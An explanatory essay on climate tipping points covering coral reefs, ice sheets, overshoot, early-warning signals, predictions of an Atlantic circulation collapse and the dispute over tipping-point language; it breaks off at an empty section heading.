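Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible change, because cooling the sea will not bring back a coral species that has died out. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) lists a higher risk of extinction among the effects that would last for decades to millennia even if global temperature came back down. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 5*, which covers paths that exceed 1.5°C and return to it by 2100, warns of "possibly permanent disruption of ecosystem functioning".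 Losing a species from one reef is less final, because larvae from elsewhere can recolonise the reef.

Whether an ice sheet can recover depends on where it is. Parts of East Antarctica rest on rock below sea level, and Ritchie and colleagues report that ice lost there would return only in a climate far colder than the pre-industrial one. In models, Greenland's ice sheet regrows at least partly if the warming reverses, but after some overshoots its lowered surface may prevent regrowth. Nobody has a practical way to rebuild an ice sheet faster than snow accumulates, so any large loss is irreversible within a human lifetime.

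Collapsed reefs can recover, at least partly, but repeated heatwaves slow the arrival of young corals and the growth of their skeletons. A reef may then fail to recover even when conditions improve. On the Chagos reefs, for example, rubble and sponges remain after the water cools. If the water is cool enough for corals to survive, people can sometimes help by transplanting them or by reducing pollution and fishing, which is like pushing x back by hand.

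### What the coral advice implies

The 2025 coral declaration came with advice to bring warming back below 1.2°C and eventually to 1°C. According to the University of Exeter's full report, this is needed to prevent "the permanent loss of coral reefs", and according to the university's press release, extensive reefs will be lost "unless global warming is reversed". This advice would make little sense if reefs could not recover in a cooler climate. The declaration therefore amounts to the first of the three claims, that reefs will not survive at a meaningful scale while warming stays above their threshold.

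The full report warns in one passage that acidification and changes in ocean currents, on top of the heat, could "prevent recovery even if global temperatures stabilize". Although this seems to go further, it too is about a world that stays warm, because temperatures can stabilize at a high level.

McField and colleagues explain the 1°C target as the lower end of the threshold range. Aiming for it guards against the possibility that the real threshold is below 1.2°C. This is a simpler explanation than hysteresis, which the target might suggest because it is below the central estimate of the threshold.

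The second claim would become true if the heat lasted long enough to destroy what reefs regrow from. Corals in the refuges that supply larvae could die, key species could go extinct, or the limestone could erode until young corals had nowhere firm to settle. Some evidence suggests that a temporary overshoot does lasting damage. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tachiiri and others, which found that corals may fare little better if warming exceeds a low target and then falls back to it than if it settles at a higher level.

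Cooling the planet would be hard, so a loss that is reversible in principle could still be permanent in practice. According to Ritchie and colleagues, current policies lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, while a realistic path back to 1.5°C by 2100 can peak at no more than about 1.8°C. Such paths require removing 7 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, compared with about 2 billion now, and returning to 1°C would require removing even more. McField and colleagues believe temperatures can feasibly be lowered if countries keep their commitments to cut emissions, including methane, and pay for large-scale carbon removal through nature restoration. If they are too optimistic, the difference between the first two claims will matter little for reefs.

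### Why a brief exceedance can be harmless

When the forcing is just above a threshold, the system drifts slowly at first because the influences on it still almost cancel out. This is why the one-line model has a grace period.

*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) shows how long such a grace period lasts. If the forcing exceeds the threshold by a quarter as much, the system drifts a quarter as fast. Its own feedback grows with the square of the distance drifted, so the feedback takes over after half the distance. Covering half the distance at a quarter of the speed takes twice as long, so the grace period doubles.

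The exact rule takes a little algebra. Let u be the system's distance from the point where its old state disappears, and let t be the time since the forcing peaked. Close to the threshold, and with suitable units for the forcing, the system follows

du/dt = (R − ct²) + ku²

The part in brackets is the exceedance. It peaks at R and falls to zero at t = ±√(R/c), so the time above the threshold is T = 2√(R/c). The constant c sets how sharply the forcing rises and falls, and ku² is the system's own feedback.

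In the borderline case between tipping and returning, the system moves at a constant speed, with u = t√(c/k). Then ku² cancels ct² at every moment, which leaves a speed of R. So R = √(c/k), and substituting c = 4R/T² gives kRT² = 4. The system runs away if R is larger than this and returns if it is smaller.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber express this in terms of something that scientists can estimate from observations:

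d × R × T² ≤ 16

Here d measures how quickly the system responds. To estimate it, one squares the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances just below the threshold and divides the result by the remaining distance to the threshold.

Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the tolerable peak to a quarter, while doubling the peak shortens the tolerable time by only about 30%. In the one-line model, where k is √3, a peak exceedance of 0.1 is safe for about 4.8 units of time and one of 0.025 for about 9.6. The grace period in the earlier example was shorter, at 3.6 units, because the forcing jumped to an exceedance of 0.1 and stayed there.

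The team tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight, for example because of haze. The region now reflects about 47% of sunlight, and the threshold is about 53%. The simulated monsoon could survive about 30 years above the threshold when the peak exceedance was half a percentage point, but only about 15 years when it was two points. At 2.7 points the limit was 12.7 years, slightly less than the 13.6 given by the rule. The model is too simple for the results to be forecasts, but they show that the rule works well for small exceedances and slightly overestimates the time available for larger ones.

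Because random disturbances can also tip a system, the rule can at best describe combinations of peak and duration that carry the same risk.

The forcing can also come from another tipping system. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to a slow system that temporarily pushes a faster one past its threshold. The paper applies the rule to simple models linking Greenland's ice to the Atlantic circulation, and the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon. In its introductory examples, the fast system stayed below its threshold when the link was weak, passed it and returned when the link was stronger, and tipped when the link was stronger still. A brief overshoot that is harmless to one system may therefore be dangerous to another. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of warming that passes Greenland's threshold too briefly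 to tip the ice sheet but still tips the Atlantic circulation, which reacts faster.

### Fast reefs and slow ice

A system that is 200 times slower but otherwise identical can stay above its threshold 200 times as long without tipping, because d depends on the square of the recovery rate. Central estimates are that a reef takes about ten years to change and the West Antarctic ice sheet about 2,000, a ratio of roughly 200. If the reef could exceed its threshold by a given amount for two years without tipping, an ice sheet that differed only in speed could do so for about 400 years.

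Reefs and ice sheets differ in much more than speed, and the rule fits neither well. It assumes that the forcing changes slowly compared with the system, but today's warming is fast compared with an ice sheet. On reefs, a few hot weeks can matter more than the long-term average. The general contrast still holds. Ritchie and colleagues expect all but the briefest overshoots to damage reefs irreversibly, while ice sheets may avoid tipping if the overshoot is short and warming then settles below their thresholds, though the ice that melts in the meantime still raises sea level.

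The relevant time is how long warming stays above the system's own threshold, which may be much longer than it stays above 1.5°C. If the coral threshold is 1.2°C, warming had already passed it by 2023 and would still be above it after a later return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C. The same would be true of an ice sheet with a threshold of 1.3°C. Ritchie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to around 1°C in the long run.

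They also estimated how many of twelve tipping elements would tip on different temperature paths, using published ranges for thresholds and response times. "As likely as not" here means a probability of 33 to 66%, and "likely" means anything higher.

| Temperature path | Number of elements that tip |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.5°C | Three, as likely as not |
| Stays at 2°C | Five, as likely as not |
| Peaks at 2°C, back to 1.5°C within 100 years | Three, as likely as not |
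| Stays at 3°C | Eight, likely |
| Peaks at 3°C, back to 1.5°C within 100 years | Four, likely |

On these figures, if warming returns from 2°C within a century, the count is the same as if it had never exceeded 1.5°C, and the chance that five elements tip falls below 10%. The return from 3°C is mostly hypothetical, because Ritchie and colleagues consider the necessary rate of carbon removal infeasible. They also used older threshold estimates, centred on 4°C for the Atlantic circulation and 3.5°C for the Amazon. In the 2025 report, both are at risk below 2°C, the Amazon partly because of deforestation, so the counts may be too low.

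Another reason for caution is that Ritchie and colleagues state the inverse-square rule the wrong way round when they explain it. They write that if a system can safely spend 100 years above its threshold with a peak exceedance of 0.1°C, it can spend only 25 years there with a peak of 0.2°C. The original formula gives 100/√2, or about 71 years. They say their risk estimates use this theory. The error may affect only the explanation, but if it also entered the calculations, the estimates for high peaks would be too pessimistic relative to those for low ones.

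A shorter overshoot is not always safer. Some systems tip because the forcing changes too fast, and in one simple model of the Atlantic circulation, some fast overshoots are more dangerous than slower ones. According to the University of Exeter's full report, removing carbon dioxide quickly after an overshoot could also set off swings in the Atlantic circulation that last for centuries.

### Why observation alone cannot establish irreversibility

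Calling a loss irreversible means claiming that no path the future could take, within the limits the speaker sets, includes a recovery. The lack of recovery so far cannot establish this, because the world has followed only one path and that path isn't over.

A claim that a change is irreversible is easier to test if it names a period and a temperature. Surveyors could confirm that a reef did not regain 10% coral cover during ten years in which warming stayed above 1.4°C. But they could not directly test whether the same reef would recover at 1°C unless the climate cooled, and long-term global warming has not yet reversed. Individual reefs that get several cool years offer a partial test, as do records of ice sheets in past climates. It is even harder to establish that no available method could restore a system, because people may not have tried them all.

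Scientists therefore need a model to work out what would happen under conditions that haven't occurred. Reese's team could cool the simulated ocean around Thwaites and see what happened, which nobody can do with the real glacier. How sure they can be that a change is irreversible depends on how good the model is. For extinction, the model is hardly more than the fact that a species with no living members cannot reproduce, which few people would doubt. For Thwaites, it includes uncertain assumptions about how ice melts and slides. For reefs, even the detailed CERES model leaves out some of the feedbacks most likely to stop a damaged reef from recovering, so it cannot show whether cooling would be enough.

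## Whether a crossing can be detected as it happens

Showing that a change is irreversible takes a detailed model of the system. Many researchers have hoped to detect an approaching threshold without such a model, from the system's fluctuations alone. They have tried this most prominently on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), with results ranging from a collapse in the middle of this century to no collapse at all.

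### Critical slowing down

Near a threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks, which researchers call critical slowing down. Let x be the system's distance from its state of rest, k the rate at which it recovers, and s the strength of the random shocks that keep disturbing it:

dx/dt = −kx + random shocks of strength s

Two measurable quantities then depend on k:

variance = s²/2k

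one-step autocorrelation = e^(−k)

The variance measures the size of the fluctuations, and the autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the one before, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a perfect match). If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5s² to 5s², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Shocks then take about ten time steps to fade instead of about one.

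Most of this rise comes near the threshold. In the one-line model, k is 2 with no forcing and falls to 1 when the forcing is 71% of the way to the threshold, so the variance has only doubled by then. The forcing is 99.6% of the way there before k falls to 0.1.

Slow fluctuations are also harder to measure, because a record of a given length contains fewer of them. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives a formula for the typical error in the variance. As a share of the variance, the error is √(2/kT), where T is the length of the record. With 50 time steps, it is 20% when k is 1 and 63% when k is 0.1.

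### False alarms and missed alarms

Even if k hasn't changed, variance can rise because the shocks have become stronger, and autocorrelation can rise because they last longer, for example when the weather over the ocean becomes more persistent. A real fall in k may also be harmless, since some systems recover more slowly under pressure but have no second state to tip into. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) adds that slowing down does not show how big the coming change is. Simulations of Greenland, for instance, have produced stable states in which only the north or only the south has lost its ice.

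Better measurements can cause a false alarm too. In 2021, the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported warning signals in eight indirect measures of the AMOC. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, objected that before 1950, the salinity data behind some of these signals had measurements for only a few percent of grid boxes in a typical month. The dataset fills an empty box with the seasonal average, which does not fluctuate, so the variance rises as real measurements replace averages. To test this, they took two climate models that showed no warning signal and deleted the simulated data wherever the real ocean had no observations, which made warning signals appear. They also pointed out that extending Boers's trend put the collapse at about 2020.

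A system can also tip without a detected warning. If random fluctuations tip it while its old state still exists, k may hardly have fallen. Or observers may be watching the wrong quantity. In several models, according to Lohmann, the total flow of the AMOC shows no warning signal before it collapses.

Even a correct alarm shows only that a system is approaching a threshold, not that it has crossed it. The formulas describe fluctuations around an equilibrium that no longer exists beyond the threshold. If the forcing stops rising just short of the threshold, the variance can stay high indefinitely even if the system never tips. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, write that critical slowing down shows only that a system has become less stable.

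When the forcing rises quickly, the warning signal may come after the system has crossed its threshold. Lohmann simulated a simple system whose forcing rose steadily past its threshold. The system lagged behind the forcing, so variance and autocorrelation did not rise steeply until long after the crossing, shortly before the visible jump. The rise was clear across thousands of simulations but much weaker in single records, which are all that observers of the real climate have. In a fast-warming climate, a strong signal could therefore mean that the threshold is still ahead or that the system has already passed it.

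### Predicted dates for the Atlantic

The AMOC could plausibly tip because it helps to sustain itself. It carries salt northward, which helps make the water in the far north dense enough to sink, and this sinking keeps the circulation going. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the water sinks less readily and the flow weakens further. Meltwater from Greenland also dilutes the salt.

Instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so researchers look for traces of it in older records. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, where climate models link the temperature to the strength of the AMOC. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the global average, because this region warms faster than the world as a whole. They then made four assumptions:

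1. A single variable describes the AMOC, and it has the same kind of threshold as the one-line model.
2. The AMOC was in balance until a certain year, which they estimated as 1924.
3. Since then, the forcing has moved toward the threshold at a constant rate and will go on doing so.
4. The random shocks keep the same strength and have no memory.

Under these assumptions, the square of k falls in a straight line over time, and the line can be extended to zero to estimate the tipping year. Variance and autocorrelation rose clearly above their earlier range around 1970. That date is the middle of a 50-year window, so nobody could have calculated it before about 1995. Extending the line gave a tipping year of 2057. A second method, which fits the whole equation to the data, gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. The second estimate was originally eight years earlier, with a range that ScienceBlog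 reported as 2025 to 2095, but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found a coding error and corrected it in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024).

The date depends heavily on the shape of the extrapolated curve. In the straight-line fit to k², k fell from about 3.1 per year in 1924 to 1.6 in 2020, so the data cover only about half of its decline to zero. Lohmann notes that in some simple models of the AMOC, k itself falls in a straight line. If it did so here, it would reach zero around 2127, seventy years later than in the fit to k².

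The correction for global warming matters as well. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen repeated their second method with different corrections:

| Multiple of global average subtracted | Estimated tipping year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 (their choice) | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They chose 2 because it best matched a separate estimate of the AMOC between 1957 and 2004. They acknowledged that the true uncertainty is larger if their model is wrong, and that the AMOC might collapse only partly.

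To test what happens when the assumptions fail, Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the second method to artificial data from a system that has no tipping threshold but is disturbed by shocks that become more persistent over time. The method gave a tipping date every time, because it assumes that a threshold exists and estimates only when the system will reach it.

They also found that the fitted equation matches the AMOC poorly. Disturbances in the equation fade in about four months, while the AMOC in detailed climate models varies most over 5 to 100 years. A natural swing lasting decades can therefore look like a trend toward collapse. The assumption that forcing grows steadily is also doubtful, because carbon dioxide would keep rising as required only in an extreme scenario where fossil fuel use grows rapidly.

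The choice of data made the biggest difference to the estimated tipping date. With the same method and temperature measure, the date fell in this century using one dataset and after the year 3000 using another. The variance rose throughout the record only in the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used, and part of that rise was an artefact of how its compilers had filled the gaps. Allowing for these uncertainties, the possible dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

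Boers co-authored this critique, and he and his colleagues still think the AMOC has become less stable. They report that the fall in its recovery rate remains statistically significant after allowing for the uncertainties in the data. It seems reasonable to trust this finding more than a predicted tipping date, because detecting a decline in stability takes fewer assumptions, though Chen and Tung's objection about sparse early data applies to both.

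A test on a simulated collapse had similar results. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) tried to predict the date of a collapse that occurred in year 1758 of a climate simulation. Salinity data from the southern edge of the Atlantic gave a good estimate, but only from about year 1300 onward. Data from the two sections of the North Atlantic where instruments now monitor the real circulation gave inconsistent dates.

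### Physical indicators and direct measurements

A signal tied to the salt feedback might be more reliable than a general rise in fluctuations. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reports the first AMOC collapse in a widely used climate model, produced by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. The paper proposes monitoring how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the collapse. Reconstructions that combine measurements with models suggest that the real AMOC is heading the same way. The usual statistical signals were less reliable in the simulation because the results changed with the period analysed.

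This indicator shows the direction of change but not when tipping will occur. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* found that it could not be used to estimate a tipping time from reconstructions of the real ocean. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) goes further and finds no sign of an imminent collapse in the short historical record. It argues partly that if a series jumps once from low values to high ones, perhaps because the measurements changed, a 50-year moving average turns the jump into a smooth 50-year rise that looks like a gradual approach to tipping.

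The path of the Gulf Stream may be another clue. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated the ocean in fine detail. As the AMOC weakened, the current drifted gradually northward near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast, then jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites show a northward drift there between 1993 and 2024, which is indirect evidence that the AMOC is weakening. A jump would be a more alarming sign, but the observations in the paper show only the drift.

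Direct measurements of the AMOC are the best evidence in principle, but the record is short. The flow declined between 2004 and 2012, but a review, *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* (2025), cites an estimate that establishing a lasting decline with 90% confidence takes 29 to 67 years of measurements. An array that started in 2004 would reach that point between 2033 and 2071. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that the AMOC is nearing a threshold, but also notes that nobody has directly observed a significant weakening. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found warning signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but detecting them required about 550 years of monitoring.

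Climate models disagree about how far the AMOC will weaken. A 2025 study in *Nature* tested 34 models under extreme conditions, with either four times as much carbon dioxide or a huge influx of meltwater. In these simulations, the AMOC slowed by 20 to 80% this century but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. An 80% slowdown might still count as a collapse. The real AMOC carries about 17 million cubic metres of water per second, so a reduction of that size would leave about 3.4 million. Other researchers describe a simulated AMOC as collapsed when it falls below 5 million, though they measure it further north.

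A study in *Environmental Research Letters*, also from 2025, used model runs that extend beyond this century. The AMOC eventually shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These percentages aren't probabilities, because the models are not a random sample of the ways the Atlantic could behave. In many runs, the shutdown became inevitable within the next decade or two, but the collapse came 50 to 100 years later. If the real AMOC behaves like this, people could pass the threshold while the flow still looks normal.

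The 2025 Global Tipping Points report says that scientists "cannot exclude that an AMOC tipping point may already have been passed". This is true but weak, because the less scientists know about a threshold, the less they can exclude. It doesn't follow from the 2022 threshold range, since warming is only at the bottom of that range, where the triangular distribution used earlier puts the chance of a crossing at zero. The statement asserts much less than the coral declaration, though a reader could easily take it as a milder version.

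### The same emissions, different outcomes

Even with a perfect model and exact knowledge of future emissions, scientists might be unable to say whether the AMOC would collapse. Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022), in *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, ran a NASA climate model ten times with the same intermediate emissions and no added fresh water, changing only the starting conditions. After 400 years, the AMOC was still flowing in eight runs and had shut down in two. The outcomes diverged because of chance differences in how sea ice drifted and melted in the Irminger Sea, east of Greenland. With only ten runs, the true share of collapses in this model could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

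*Noise-shaped hysteresis cycles of the AMOC under increasing CO2 forcing* (Cini, Zappa and colleagues, 2025) reports three runs of a simpler model in which carbon dioxide rose very slowly, by 0.2 parts per million a year. The AMOC collapsed at different levels between 550 and 700 parts per million, so the earliest and latest collapses were more than 750 years apart. As carbon dioxide fell again, the recoveries were up to about 1,500 years apart. In one run, the AMOC recovered at a higher carbon dioxide level than the one at which it had collapsed, the reverse of ordinary hysteresis. Warning signals had some success before the collapses but also gave false alarms.

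Kopp and colleagues conclude from the NASA runs that a system like this has no threshold that can be defined by forcing alone. If it had one, identical histories of forcing would lead to the same result, even if scientists didn't know where the threshold was. In the NASA model, some runs collapsed and others survived, although carbon dioxide was the same in all ten every year.

*Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (Börner, Mehling and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the idea. The team used the same simpler model as Cini's team and ran it ten times for each of three emissions paths. The AMOC survived with low emissions, collapsed in every run with high emissions, and survived in only some runs on the intermediate path. They traced this to a level of carbon dioxide above which today's circulation is no longer stable. Above that level, the circulation can stay close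 to its old pattern for centuries or even millennia before it collapses, and the timing of the collapse is practically unpredictable. If carbon dioxide falls in the meantime, the circulation recovers in some runs, but in others it has already changed too much to recover. Börner and colleagues therefore use the term "tipping window" instead of tipping point.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year above the critical level brings a 1 in 500 chance of irreversible collapse. After a century, the AMOC would be lost in 18% of otherwise similar cases (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Scientists could correctly announce in every case that carbon dioxide had passed the critical level, but if they announced that the AMOC was lost, they would be wrong in 82% of cases. Warning signals would not help because, as Börner and colleagues point out, they cannot be used to distinguish the model runs that will collapse from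 those that won't.

So the AMOC can lose its stability at a certain level of forcing, and scientists could in principle declare that the world had passed that level. But the moment when collapse becomes unavoidable also depends on the state of the ocean and ice. Before that moment, scientists can give only a probability of collapse for a given path of emissions. Cini's team likewise recommends setting limits for the AMOC in terms of probability. Such an estimate is useful for policy but almost impossible to check, because there is only one Atlantic and a 20% probability of collapse is compatible with either outcome.

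Neither model provides a forecast. The simpler one leaves out Greenland's meltwater, and Börner's team warns against treating its results as reliable projections. But the NASA model is much more detailed and its runs also split, so the effect isn't limited to simple models.

### How long recognition takes

Scientists have sometimes recognised a crossing only decades later. Simulations published in 2024 showed that Pine Island Glacier had gone through a phase of irreversible retreat in the twentieth century. A sudden halt of the AMOC would show up quickly in measurements, but a slow decline could take decades to distinguish from natural variation, and by then the collapse might have been unavoidable for a long time.

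Researchers still cannot pinpoint when some climate transitions tipped, even thousands of years later. North Africa has repeatedly switched between a wet climate, with vegetation across much of the Sahara, and a dry one. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* (2024) examined two of these switches in a sediment core. One took about 1,800 years, from roughly 380,200 to 378,400 years ago. The study concludes that neither of the two natural candidates for the tipping point, the last strong wet spell about 379,200 years ago and the end of the shift 800 years later, can be shown to be the actual moment of tipping.

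The same core does show a warning more than a thousand years before each switch, when the climate began to flicker, with extreme wet or dry episodes that lasted 20 to 80 years and recurred at regular intervals. People living through this could have noticed that something was changing, but they could have identified the last wet spell only once the next one was long overdue.

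## Criticism of tipping-point language, and the case for declaring early

Scientists often cannot confirm that a system has tipped until decades afterward. They have to rely on incomplete evidence if they want to announce a crossing while people can still use the information. Some climate researchers think such announcements do more harm than good, and that the phrase "tipping point" is part of the problem.

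In January 2025, nine months before the coral declaration, Kopp and colleagues made this case in *Nature Climate Change*. They judged the term "tipping point" by how well it serves science and policy, and argued that tipping points are not well defined, do not create the kind of urgency that leads to action, and do not help governments set targets. The complaint is almost as old as the term's use in climate science. A 2006 *Nature* editorial objected that talk of tipping points put too much weight on deeply uncertain science and might lead to fatalism.

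### One label for very different changes

Researchers now apply the term "tipping point" to the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon, and also to social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. Kopp and colleagues doubt that anyone can learn much about all of these from one framework. In social systems, whether a tipping point is good or bad also depends on who is speaking. In December 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences", which many campaigners at that month's climate summit would have welcomed.

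Tim Lenton told the news site Grist that the critique misrepresented the work he and others had done to clarify the term. He added that tipping points are real and that readers might come away thinking they don't exist. Kopp and colleagues don't claim that tipping points don't exist, and they call many of the changes important and well worth studying. Lenton and three colleagues also published a two-page reply in the same journal.

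In 2026, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, including Lenton and Manjana Milkoreit, gave a longer answer on definitions in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*. They concede that people often use "tipping point" imprecisely, and they propose requiring three properties: feedback strong enough to sustain the change, a threshold, and persistence, which makes the change hard to reverse. If any of these is weak or missing, they would call the change an important transition but not a tipping point in the strict sense.

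They also accept that a threshold is rarely a single number. The Amazon's depends on at least temperature, rainfall, dry-season intensity and deforestation, so the more forest people clear, the less warming it takes to tip it. Abrams and colleagues call this a "tipping surface". The idea answers the complaint that one figure in degrees is too simple, but it does not explain the NASA simulations in which the Atlantic circulation collapsed in some runs and survived in others under identical emissions, because a surface defined by outside conditions still assigns only one outcome to each set of conditions.

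Börner and Dijkstra, two specialists in the mathematics of tipping, also find the current definitions unsatisfactory. Their paper *To tip or not to tip* (2026) points out that "tipping point" used to mean a threshold but now often means an event. The 2025 *Global Tipping Points Report*, for example, defines it as something that "occurs" when change becomes self-perpetuating. This blurs the difference between passing a threshold and the transition itself, which may come much later, or not at all if the forcing falls again.

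They propose to define a tipping *event* that researchers can test for in data. At first the system responds roughly in proportion to the forcing. Then a self-amplifying feedback drives it away from that proportional response, and finally it settles into a new regime for at least as long as the transition took. This is much clearer than the IPCC's definition, but researchers can confirm an event only after the new regime has lasted that long. A reef that takes ten years to collapse would qualify about twenty years after the collapse began. If the West Antarctic ice sheet's transition took 2,000 years, it would qualify after about 4,000. The definition therefore clarifies what a declaration means without making it easier to justify declaring early.

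Börner and Dijkstra fear that tipping theory could fall out of favour as catastrophe theory did. Catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change, became popular in the 1970s in fields from biology to economics, but lost support after people applied it loosely to systems that didn't fit its assumptions.

### Whether the phrase moves people to act

The scientists who brought the term "tipping point" into climate research wanted to create urgency. Kopp and colleagues argue that urgency is not enough, because people tend to prepare for threats that seem certain, nearby and imminent, and most tipping points seem none of these. Democracies often change policy after what political scientists call a focusing event, a visible crisis that makes people demand a response. New York City put large sums into climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Kopp told Grist that nobody would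 announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing."

In 2014, scientists came fairly close to announcing that the West Antarctic ice sheet had crossed a tipping point. The later declaration that coral reefs had crossed one was an attempt to make a tipping point news. But the bleaching of the reefs was also a disaster that people could photograph, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention was due to the tipping point and how much to the bleaching.

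Kopp and colleagues admit that direct evidence on audiences is scarce. They cite Bellamy (2023), *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, as a sign that tipping points make people doubt that action will work. Rob Bellamy, of the University of Manchester, surveyed 1,773 people chosen to represent the British public. A quarter had heard of none of the ten tipping points on his list, which did not include coral reefs, and only a fifth knew about the Atlantic circulation. The best known, at 58%, was the loss of Arctic sea ice, which most researchers no longer count as a tipping point, at least in summer.

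Bellamy then showed people a map of the ten tipping points with their main impacts and asked how well humanity would respond.

| Expected response | To climate change in general | To tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly to extremely effective | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Fairly to extremely ineffective | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| Don't know | 10.7% | 15.7% |

The share expecting an effective response is 8.8 percentage points lower for tipping points, but the share expecting an ineffective one is only 3.1 points higher. The share answering "don't know" is 5.0 points higher. Most of the difference therefore comes from people being unsure, a reasonable reaction to something they have just read about for the first time. The survey also had no comparison group that heard nothing about tipping points, so it cannot show that the phrase discourages anyone. Majorities supported all six kinds of response Bellamy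 offered, from 56% for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to 83% for energy efficiency.

An online experiment with 381 people is better suited to the question. Both Bellamy and Kopp and colleagues cite it. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read that unchecked emissions would change the climate steadily, and others to read that the climate would change abruptly once it passed tipping points. Another group read nothing about the climate.

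People who read about tipping points rated abrupt change as more likely than those who read about steady change did, at an average of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.8. They did not find climate change more catastrophic or less controllable, and they had no less faith that people could do something about it. Participants could also pledge part of a possible €50 prize to an environmental group. Those who had read either forecast pledged about €7 more than those who had read nothing, with no significant difference between the two forecasts.

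In this experiment, the idea of tipping points neither motivated people nor made them give up. This counts equally against the critics' fear of fatalism and the hope that the phrase is unusually motivating. But most participants were already worried about the climate, and the text mentioned no particular ice sheet or forest, so a more vivid message might have had more effect.

The older studies that Bellamy summarises had mixed findings. In a survey of 404 people, *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down, left them more concerned about climate change, but they thought abrupt change was less likely and further off. Among 287 people at the University of East Anglia, the idea of tipping points evoked a strong narrative of helplessness and social collapse.

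None of these studies tested the message that a system has *already* passed its tipping point. Their results for warnings about future thresholds may not carry over to that message, because it may leave people with nothing to prevent. The link between tipping points and "doomism" is still a hypothesis, which Kopp and colleagues say researchers should test. Lenton replies that in his experience the phrase helps people understand the risks, but this evidence is anecdotal. According to Scientific American, even the critics grant that tipping points can be useful in public messaging if scientists are clear about definitions and uncertainty.

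### Mistaking 1.5°C for a threshold

Kopp and colleagues imagine that scientists knew the ice sheets and reefs would be lost if warming stayed above exactly 1.50°C. Extreme measures to stop at 1.49°C, even spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, might then make sense. But real thresholds are known far less precisely, and governments chose the 1.5°C limit largely because of the economic harm and the danger to vulnerable people above it.

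Many people have nevertheless confused the limit with a threshold. Interviews and surveys in 2017 found that the confusion was common even among participants in international climate negotiations, and the phrase "the 1.5°C tipping point" appears in news stories and scientific papers. Elisabeth Gilmore, a co-author of the critique, said in Rutgers University's announcement that "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse". She wanted to counter the idea that cutting emissions stops being worthwhile at 1.50°C.

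People who believe 1.5°C is a cliff edge may give up once the world passes it. Others may notice that nothing dramatic happened that year and trust scientists less the next time. Kopp and colleagues base the prediction about trust on research into false alarms in weather forecasting, where the public finds out within hours whether a tornado came. Nobody alive today will see the outcome for an ice sheet, so the loss of trust could be smaller, or it could come from people who assume that slow change is safe. The prediction can soon be tested, because long-term warming is likely to pass 1.5°C within the next decade.

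Researchers on tipping points have contributed to the confusion. The 2022 review put 1.5°C in its title, though it found nothing physically special about that temperature. The 2025 report says that exceeding 1.5°C "puts the world in a danger zone", but also that every fraction of a degree matters. Lenton and colleagues could hardly avoid the number, since several of their central estimates are around 1.5°C. But their claim that reefs are more than 99% likely to tip if warming settles at 1.5°C comes close to naming a physical threshold. If many reefs continued to thrive in that climate, the scientists would lose credibility because of their own claim rather than a public misreading of it.

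Kopp and colleagues suggest "potential surprises" as a replacement, a phrase from the US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment. It is meant for outcomes with a high impact and an *unknown* likelihood, which the IPCC currently groups with outcomes known to be unlikely. The phrase suits the Atlantic circulation well but reefs badly, since further heavy losses there would surprise nobody. Their recommendation to name the specific property instead of using a label is more useful. "Thwaites Glacier will probably collapse if the ocean stays this warm" is longer than "Thwaites has passed its tipping point", but a reader can tell what would make it false.

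### The dispute over what the coral declaration does to reefs

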